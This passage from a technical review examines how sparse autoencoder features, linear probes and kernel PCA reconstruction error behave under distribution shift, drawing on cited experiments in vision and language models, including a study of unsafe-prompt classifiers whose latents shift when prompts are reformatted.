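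A probe at right angles to $a_2$, scaled to give 1 on $a_1$, solves this perfectly. It returns $s_1$ when features 1 and 2 occur together and $-s_3$ when features 2 and 3 do. But if features 1 and 3 occur together in new data, the same probe returns $s_1 - s_3$, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 62.5%. Two principal components would still reconstruct every activation exactly, so the reconstruction error would not reveal this drop.

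A decoder can still recover $s_1$ if it is given all three directions and the constraint that at most two features are active. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested whether sparse autoencoders do this. They generated artificial activations from between 50 and 10,000 concepts, withheld some combinations of concepts from training, and tested on those combinations.

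They compared the autoencoders with *sparse coding*, which solves a separate problem for each activation $x$:

$$\min_f\ \tfrac12\|x - Wf\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|.$$

Here $W$ is the dictionary, and the last term favours codes with few active entries. An autoencoder's encoder instead computes the code in one pass, using weights learned from the training combinations.

Sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. With a learned dictionary and up to 500 concepts, it reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With more than 500 concepts, it learned a poor dictionary and was less accurate than the probe. Codes from sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the raw activations for any number of concepts.

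Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that the directions in an autoencoder's dictionary were themselves wrong. The encoder had adapted to the old combinations, but replacing it with sparse coding while keeping the dictionary hardly improved the results.

Their experiments on real language models do not include distribution shift. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, raw activations 95.6% and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%. They point out that no public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts, so it is still unknown whether this failure is common in real models.

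### Sparse features in vision models

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, report that sparse features improve generalisation to new kinds of image, contrary to the conclusion of Kantamneni and colleagues. They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet's thousand classes, using either an image model's embeddings or the latents of an autoencoder fitted to those embeddings. They tested the classifiers on newly collected photographs, pencil sketches, photographs chosen to be difficult, and artistic renditions such as paintings and cartoons. The table gives the accuracy with the original embeddings and, in brackets, the change in percentage points with sparse features.

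| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.23% (+0.61) | 79.67% (+2.18) | 80.14% (−1.86) |
| New photographs | 75.00% (+0.46) | 70.16% (+2.38) | 68.61% (−2.23) |
| Sketches | 62.18% (+1.20) | 53.50% (+0.33) | 28.75% (−3.38) |
| Difficult photographs | 58.19% (+3.64) | 42.07% (−2.51) | 5.00% (−2.39) |
| Artistic renditions | 75.15% (−8.84) | 57.54% (−1.77) | 27.34% (−4.13) |

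These figures are less favourable than the paper's conclusion. Sparse features did better in only 5 of the 12 comparisons on shifted images. DINOv2 gained 3.6 points on difficult photographs but lost 8.8 on artistic renditions, more than its three gains combined. CLIP's gain on new photographs is about the same as its gain on ImageNet, so it probably reflects a better classifier rather than greater robustness. ResNet did worse throughout, which Olson and colleagues attribute to its training on ImageNet alone.

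The remaining disagreement could have several causes. Olson and colleagues trained their autoencoders and classifiers on the same ImageNet images, with 1.2 million labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on general text, and had at most 1,024 labelled prompts. The vision classifiers also used every latent (12,288 for DINOv2, compared with 1,536 dimensions in the embedding), whereas the language probes used a small selection.

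The baselines also differed. Kantamneni and colleagues tuned their logistic regression by cross-validation, while Olson and colleagues trained all classifiers with the same settings and acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the original embeddings. One control supports Olson and colleagues' result. Autoencoders trained without the sparsity penalty gave results similar to the original embeddings, so the extra latents alone don't explain the gains.

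The kind of shift probably matters most. A sketch of a shark keeps the outline of the photograph, so a latent that responds to the outline can carry over, but a French sentence may share hardly any words with its English original. A theorem by Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, makes this more precise. Suppose that the correct label depends on at most $k$ of $n$ features, and consider only rules that also use at most $k$ features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about

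$$\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon}$$

training examples are enough for the following guarantee, where $d$ measures how flexible the rules are. With high probability, every such rule that fits the examples perfectly has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on any new data in which the features used by the rule or by the correct label have the same joint distribution as before. All the other features may change arbitrarily.

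The condition has to cover the features the rule uses as well as those that determine the label. If the label is $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0 throughout training, a rule that flips its answer when $x_2$ is 1 fits the training data perfectly but fails whenever $x_2$ is 1. The living-room latent violates the condition more simply, because it doesn't activate in French. Using few latents therefore helps only if the shift doesn't affect those latents.

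Aaronson and colleagues prove a similar result for rules that depend on a low-dimensional subspace, which would cover a probe on a few principal components. The result requires the projections of the old and new activations onto the relevant subspace to match. For the part of the subspace that the probe uses, a user can check this without labels by comparing the two sets of coordinates. The part that determines the correct label is unknown, so passing this check does not guarantee that the requirement is met.

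### The same request in a different wrapper

Changes much smaller than a switch of language or drawing style can also alter which latents are active. Mei and Ma (2026) show this in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* with 1,000 English prompts and 27 autoencoders from eight language models. They left the request itself intact and added irrelevant context, wrapped the prompt in a different format, or made local edits to punctuation and wording. They read the latents at the same token of the original request each time.

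For each latent, the researchers computed the change in strength between the original prompt and each variant. They kept the latents whose large changes recurred in at least four out of five cases and mostly in the same direction. In all 27 autoencoders, added context and wrappers produced larger recurring changes than local edits did. On variants not used for the selection, the selected latents changed in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen latents from the same pool.

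A latent can keep its meaning despite such a change. For example, one that tracks formatted text should respond when someone adds formatting. This becomes a problem when a classifier that should depend only on the request gives weight to that latent.

Mei and Ma measured this with linear classifiers trained to recognise unsafe prompts from the latents of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. If $w_f$ is the weight on latent $f$ and $\delta_f$ is the change in its strength, the classifier's score changes by exactly

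$$\sum_f w_f\,\delta_f.$$

A latent with a weight of 0.1 that moves by 3 affects the score six times as much as one with a weight of 1 that moves by 0.05. People usually interpret such a classifier by inspecting its largest weights, which can miss the latents that cause its errors. The latents chosen for their recurring changes altered the score about 11 times as much as other latents with similar weights in Gemma, and about 17 times as much in Llama.

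Up to 20 latents per prompt accounted for 43% of the total absolute contribution in Gemma and 56% in Llama. They also helped to predict which prompts the classifier would repeatedly get wrong. Predictions based only on the classifier's margin on the original prompt had an AUC of 0.863 in Gemma and 0.901 in Llama. Adding the selected latents raised the AUC to 0.935 and 0.958, close to the results with all the latents. These experiments tested only the classifier, not the language model's own answers.

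### Labels and causal effects

A coordinate can also be useful for reasons unrelated to the property it seems to track. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished text by ChatGPT from text by people with an AUC of 0.82. It responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, and in that data set the machine-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop. The latent would probably be of little use on a data set where human texts also end in a full stop.

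Inspecting a latent makes such problems easier to find, but running an ordinary probe on other text can also reveal them. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran theirs on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was also most active on punctuation. The automatic descriptions of latents are sometimes wrong even without any shift. One latent that identified Italian subjects almost perfectly was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

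Few studies directly test whether feature descriptions survive a shift. In Karmacharya and colleagues' image experiments, the labels held up less well on shifted images. The evidence on causal effects is more encouraging but very narrow, since the check of realigned dictionaries covered at most nine latents. A better experiment would test both the description and the causal effect of the same latents on the same new data. If a latent's description fails but its effect persists, it may only be mislabeled, whereas a latent that loses its effect no longer helps explain the model's output.

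### Latents that recur across seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often latents fail to reappear across training runs without any distribution shift. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the share of these unstable latents to roughly 8% but no further.

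Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings more than three times as often as those of stable latents, which more often mentioned phrases. Deleting unstable latents damaged the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable latents.

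The unstable latents rarely recur individually, but their directions concentrate in a subspace that recurs across runs. In an artificial example of how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 features in a single plane within a 32-dimensional space, alongside 80 features in general directions. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. For the 20 in the plane, they found different directions each time, and a given latent reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The three latents that can represent a circle at any rotation are a smaller case of the same ambiguity.

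In GPT-2, the shared subspace has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or about 59% to 65% of the 768 activation dimensions. Two random subspaces of that size would already overlap by about 60%, so recovering the shared subspace in every run is less impressive than recovering a two-dimensional plane.

In a control using a GPT-2 with random weights, most latents no longer recurred, but their automatic descriptions could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects anything the network has learned.

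Training dozens of autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run. Their best single predictor was *crowding*, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. On Pythia-70M, a small language model, more crowded latents were more stable. The researchers had expected isolated directions to recur more, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in which direction is learned. Crowding alone predicted stability with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often a latent was active. Six statistics together reached 0.869.

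The matches found for crowded latents appear to be genuine, not just neighbours in the other dictionary that happen to be close enough to count. Lim, Dasari and colleagues compared when the latents were active. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03.

This result is compatible with the shared subspace of Gerasimov and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Many latents can lie in the same subspace of several hundred dimensions without their directions being close to one another.

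### From seeds to shifts

Stability across seeds does not guarantee stability under shift. PCA and exact kernel PCA do not use a random seed, but their components can still rotate when the data change. In GPT-2, the PCA components rotated between ordinary web text and financial filings.

A feature with a high reappearance rate can still have a misleading label. All 96 autoencoders saw the same text, so if length and praise coincide in it, every run can learn the same latent for length, and a researcher can mistake it for praise. Lim, Dasari and colleagues also kept the data and their order fixed, which they suspect made the runs easier to match. They didn't test a different order.

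Variation between seeds is still a useful baseline. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, a latent reappeared in a run with a different seed 75% of the time on average. Peng and colleagues used the same dictionary size and matching threshold, and found that only 26% to 59% of directions recurred between autoencoders trained on different collections of text. This suggests that fewer features recur when the data changes than when the seed changes, but the two experiments used different models, so the comparison is rough.

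There are also reasons to expect some connection between recurring across seeds and staying useful under shift. Latents that recur across seeds tend to be active more often, and the theory of Peng and colleagues predicts that features frequent in two collections will appear in both dictionaries. Latents for rare substrings seem more likely to disappear when the text changes. To test the connection directly, one could estimate how often each latent used in the eight shifted data sets reappears across seeds, then check whether the ones that recur lose less of their AUC. But an autoencoder trained mostly on English text might well learn the living-room latent in every run, and that latent would still be inactive on French.

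## Whether reconstruction error reveals a shift

Users need labelled examples from the new data to check whether a feature still means the same thing, and they seldom have them. Reconstruction error can be computed without labels. If components fitted on old activations cannot accurately reconstruct a new activation, it is probably unlike the old ones, and its coordinates may be misleading. It is much less certain that a well-reconstructed activation is safe to interpret.

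### Measuring the error in kernel space

A user of kernel PCA could convert the compressed point back into an activation and measure the error in activation space, but the error would depend on the conversion method. In the example with fitting points −1, 0 and 1 and a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the input at 2 has an error of 0.77 with the fixed-point iteration and 1.47 with the distance method.

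Hoffmann avoided this problem in 2007, in *Kernel PCA for novelty detection*, by measuring the error in kernel space. This takes no pre-image, because Pythagoras' theorem holds there too. The squared distance from a mapped activation to the sample mean is the sum of its squared coordinates and its squared error, so

$$e(x)^2 = \tilde k(x,x) - \sum_{j=1}^p z_j(x)^2,$$

where

$$\tilde k(x,x) = k(x,x) - \frac2n\sum_i k(x,x_i) + \frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,m} k(x_i,x_m).$$

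We can compute everything on the right from kernel values. For the input at 2, the squared distance from the mean is 1.13. With both components kept, the squared coordinates add up to 0.51, leaving a squared error of 0.62.

| Input | Squared distance from the mean | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fitting point) | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 1 (fitting point) | 0.47 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.62 |
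| 4 | 1.63 | 1.55 |
| Very large | 1.63 | 1.56 |

The inputs 0.5 and 2 have nearly the same leading coordinate, as do 4 and the middle fitting point, but the reconstruction error differs between the inputs in each pair. Distance from the mean alone is a cruder warning, since the fitting point at 1 is farther from the mean than the new input at 0.5. The error levels off at 1.56, so it can flag a distant input but not show how distant it is.

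The error also depends on the kernel. With $(xy+1)^2$ and both components kept, the error is zero for every input, because the two components span all the variation this kernel can represent in a single number. Linear PCA with one component also has zero error for every input on the line. An input at 4 still has unusually large coordinates in both maps, but checking only the error will miss it.

*Sparse Kernel PCA for Outlier Detection* (2018) describes Hoffmann's rule, which treats an input as an outlier if its reconstruction error exceeds a chosen threshold. The threshold should be set using familiar data that was not used in the fit. In the example, all three fitting points have zero error, so a threshold based on them would reject even the input at 0.5.

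### Why activation length matters

Fang, Tao and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in 2024, in the original version of *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They fitted their maps to the last hidden layer of image classifiers. Their main test used ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and four sets of unfamiliar photographs: plants (from iNaturalist), scenes (SUN and Places) and textures. They set each detector's cutoff to accept 95% of ImageNet test images and measured its *false positive rate*, the share of unfamiliar images it also accepted. A detector that guesses has a false positive rate of 95%.

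Plain PCA accepted 84.41% of the unfamiliar images on average, and about 98% of the scenes. Its AUC on the scenes was only 0.45, so the scenes tended to have smaller reconstruction errors than ImageNet images.

In 2024, Fang and colleagues attributed this failure to data that no flat subspace can separate. The 2025 extended version of *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives the more specific reason that familiar and unfamiliar images produce activations of different lengths, so centring the unfamiliar activations on the mean of the familiar ones puts them in misleading positions.

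An activation's length can also distort its reconstruction error directly. Without centring, for example, a familiar activation of length 10 with 10% of its squared length outside the kept subspace has a squared error of 10. An unfamiliar activation of length 3 that lies entirely outside the subspace has a smaller squared error, 9. After both are scaled to length one, the squared errors are 0.1 and 1, so the unfamiliar activation has the larger error.

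The cosine kernel scales each activation to length one. Fang and colleagues took this idea from an existing detector that does the same and then measures the distance to the activation's nearest neighbours in the training set. They applied a Gaussian kernel to the scaled activations to preserve those distances, and used random Fourier features to keep the computation manageable.

The table gives false positive rates for ResNet50 with standard training.

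| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 95.46% | 97.98% | 97.99% | 46.22% | 84.41% |
| Gaussian kernel | 94.46% | 95.17% | 94.80% | 95.09% | 94.88% |
| Cosine kernel | 67.25% | 75.53% | 82.48% | 8.33% | 58.40% |
| Cosine-Gaussian kernel | 50.07% | 62.56% | 72.76% | 9.02% | 48.60% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.00% | 68.82% | 76.28% | 11.77% | 53.97% |

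The Gaussian kernel without scaling did no better than guessing on any of the four sets. A width that is too small would produce this result, because when every kernel value between different activations is close to zero, any new activation has a squared error of about $1+1/n$, whether familiar or not. A very large width doesn't help either, because the method then approaches linear PCA and has the same problem with length. Some width in between might do better, but scaling the activations removes the cause of the problem.

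Most of the cosine-Gaussian kernel's improvement over PCA is not evidence that activations are curved, because 26 of the 36 percentage points come from the cosine kernel, which only adds scaling to linear PCA. The Gaussian step accounts for the other ten. A polynomial kernel on the scaled activations made detection worse, with an average false positive rate of 68.01%.

### Comparisons with other detectors

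The cosine-Gaussian kernel beat nearest neighbours on all four image sets. It also had a lower average false positive rate, 32.11% against 38.47%, after *contrastive training*, which trains the network to give images of the same class similar activations. Kernel PCA also needs much less time and memory. In the extended version, it took less than a millisecond and under 100 megabytes per detector, while nearest neighbours took about 16 milliseconds per image and needed 20 gigabytes to store the training activations.

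A simpler competitor is the *energy score*, which uses only the classifier's outputs $f_1,\dots,f_c$, one for each class:

$$E = \log\sum_{i=1}^c e^{f_i}.$$

High values indicate a confident classifier. With standard training, this score had lower false positive rates than the cosine-Gaussian kernel on both sets of scenes (59.26% and 64.92%), although its average rate was higher. Fang and colleagues say that after contrastive training their detectors beat the other methods on every image set, but in their table the energy score was slightly better on iNaturalist and Places.

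Reconstruction error also works when combined with other scores. One method multiplies a score based on the network's outputs by $1 - e/\|x\|$, where $e$ is the PCA error and $\|x\|$ is the activation's length. When the output score came from ReAct, which caps unusually large entries of the activation, this combination had an average false positive rate of 18.66%. Replacing the PCA error with the cosine-Gaussian error reduced the rate to 17.68%.

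That gain of about one point came entirely from Textures, where the rate fell from 18.67% to 12.57%. On the other three sets, the kernel did slightly worse than PCA. The PCA error in this combination is already divided by length, so PCA gets part of the benefit of scaling without a kernel. This experiment gives little support for using a nonlinear kernel once a detector corrects for length and also uses the outputs.

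### Choosing better landmarks

The 2025 extension replaced the random features with a Nyström approximation, which improved the results considerably. Its 2,048 landmarks are the training images with the lowest energy scores, meaning those on which the classifier is least confident.

| Setting (ResNet50) | Random features, 2024 | Low-energy landmarks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 48.60% | 38.15% |
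| Contrastive training | 32.11% | 20.09% |
| Combined with ReAct | 17.68% | 15.26% |

The choice of landmarks explains this improvement, because landmarks chosen at random gave an average false positive rate of 49.94% with standard training, about the same as random features. High-energy landmarks gave 58.23%. Fang and colleagues argue that random landmarks leave gaps near the edge of the familiar data. Familiar images in those gaps have large errors, so the user must set a high cutoff, which accepts more unfamiliar images. Landmarks near the edge would allow a lower cutoff. The energy score is itself a detector, so choosing landmarks by energy probably adds some information from the classifier's outputs.

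The new landmarks made one kind of shift harder to detect. On Textures, the false positive rate rose from 9.02% to 13.16% with standard training and from 10.23% to 24.49% with contrastive training. A user expecting textures would be better off with the 2024 detector, but the averages don't show this.

The extension reports an average false positive rate of 38.15%, identical to the best detector's, and an AUC of 0.354 for the plain Gaussian kernel with landmarks. These can't both be right, because a detector that accepts 95% of familiar images and 38.15% of unfamiliar ones must have an AUC of at least 0.587. One of the two reported numbers is presumably a copying error, so they should not count as evidence that a Gaussian kernel works without scaling.

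The advantage also depends on the network. On a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention layers, the low-energy detector had an average false positive rate of 41.92%. The energy score alone did slightly better, at 40.97%. ViM, which combines the outputs with the length of the activation outside a linear principal subspace, had a rate of 38.83%. Adding the two kernel detectors together lowered the average to 32.20% but raised the rate on Textures to 56.38%.

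All these detectors need tuning. The kernel width matters a great deal, especially with landmarks, and the best number of components differs between the two approximations. Fang and colleagues list the need for careful manual tuning as a limitation of their 2024 method. This is a serious limitation because a user who doesn't know what shift to expect has no examples of it to tune on.

### Comparing sparse latents

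A sparse autoencoder could also flag activations that it reconstructs badly. Karmacharya and colleagues instead look at which latents an image activates. They train autoencoders at several layers of an image classifier and store the average latent vector of each ImageNet class. For a new image, they take the class the classifier predicts, $\hat c$, and compute the cosine similarity between the image's latents $f_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and that class's average, $\mu_{\hat c,\ell}$. The score is the mean over the set of layers $L$,

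$$S = \frac1{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}\frac{f_\ell\cdot\mu_{\hat c,\ell}}{\|f_\ell\|\,\|\mu_{\hat c,\ell}\|},$$

and a low value marks the image as unfamiliar. Cosine similarity ignores the overall strength of the latents, much as the cosine kernel ignores the length of an activation.

On eight sets of images under semantic shift, the detector had an average AUC of 0.924 on a vision transformer, against 0.894 for the best of seven alternatives. Its average false positive rate was 26.4%, against 33.9% for the best alternative. On ResNet50, the detector's AUC was barely higher than ViM's (0.896 against 0.893), and ViM had the lower false positive rate (29.3% against 30.5%).

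These averages depend heavily on the choice of images. On the vision transformer, the sparse detector accepted only 3.5% of handwritten digits, but few users need a detector to distinguish those from everyday photographs. It accepted 83.8% of the images in SSB-Hard, whose classes resemble those of ImageNet.

These rates are also not comparable with those of Fang and colleagues, even for the same network design. With ResNet50 on iNaturalist, ViM has a false positive rate of 68.86% in the tables of Fang and colleagues and 31.5% in those of Karmacharya and colleagues. Different network weights may explain the gap.

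The best layer for detection also depended on the type of shift. Artistic renditions were easiest to detect at the final layer, while textures and artificially corrupted photographs were easier to detect at earlier layers. Using several layers improved the AUC on every image set. In contrast, kernel PCA on ResNet50 did much worse at earlier layers, where the random-feature version had average false positive rates of 72% to 81%. Those tests used one layer at a time and averaged over four image sets, so an early layer could still add information about particular shifts.

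### Shifts that leave the error small

Reconstruction error does not reveal a shift within the kept components. With linear PCA, an activation can move any distance along a kept component without increasing the error. New combinations of familiar features can also leave the error unchanged. The probe on three features in a plane failed even though two components still reconstructed every activation exactly.

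Reconstruction error also fails to detect a change in how often familiar inputs occur. When kernel PCA with $(x\cdot y+1)^2$ keeps two components on the circle, every point has a squared error of 0.5. The average error therefore stays at 0.5 even for the uneven sample that made a refit rotate the components. The maximum mean discrepancy detects this shift because it compares whole samples, whereas reconstruction error is computed for one activation at a time.

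Checking the coordinates as well as the error should help. One such check is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the nearest class average relative to the variance in that direction. But in its original form it accepted 87.43% of unfamiliar images on ResNet50. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* reports that later work corrected much of its poor performance on large data sets by scaling the activations, so the activations' length seems to have been the problem here too.

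A classifier can also misclassify a familiar input that has a small reconstruction error. In *A Systematic Analysis*, simple scores based on the classifier's probabilities were best at finding misclassified images, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Deciding whether to trust a prediction therefore requires a different score from deciding whether an input is unfamiliar.

Conversely, a large reconstruction error does not always mean that the classifier is less accurate. The film-review classifier was just as accurate on business reviews, so rejecting every unfamiliar review would have discarded correct answers.

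Even a good detector lets many unfamiliar inputs through. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are unfamiliar. The low-energy kernel detector, with its average false positive rate of 38.15%, would accept about 38 of the 100 unfamiliar images. It would also reject 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so nearly nine in ten of its alarms would be false. The alarms could still help someone choose which images to inspect, but the 38 accepted images would go into any later analysis without a warning.

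### Matching the detector to the shift

Detectors tuned for one shift can miss another, so *A Systematic Analysis* examined whether it is possible to predict which detector will work best. It used distances computed by a separate model to group unfamiliar image sets into near, mid and far shifts. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best for near shifts, and scores based on the geometry of the activations became more competitive as the shift grew. On fine-tuned vision transformers, scores based on reconstruction or on the part of the activations outside a principal subspace did best in most cases.

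The paper also tests a way to choose detectors without any shifted data. It measures how tightly each network's activations cluster by class and how closely the class averages align with the final layer's weights. A model fitted on one network design, VGG-13, used these measurements to predict a shortlist of detectors for another, ResNet-18. On average, the best detector on the shortlist fell short of the best available one by 55% to 80% less than any fixed choice did.

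This comparison favours the shortlist, because the paper scores it by whichever detector on it performs best on the shifted data. A user would still have to pick one, and adding detectors to the shortlist can't lower its score. The result is good evidence that the shape of the activations affects which detectors work, but weaker evidence that a user could choose the right one in advance.

The paper also cites Harun and colleagues, who found that squeezing each class's activations more tightly together helps a network detect unfamiliar inputs but makes it generalise to them less well. Similarly, Chou and colleagues found that networks with low-dimensional activations were worse at recognising new classes. A sharp rise in reconstruction error may therefore come from a network whose features are of little use on the new data.

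All these detection experiments use image classifiers, and none tests whether a large reconstruction error predicts that a particular coordinate has lost its meaning. The translated "living room" sentences would be a good test. One could fit kernel PCA to a language model's activations on the English sentences, compute the error for each French translation, and check whether the error is largest on the sentences where a probe trained on the English coordinates fails.
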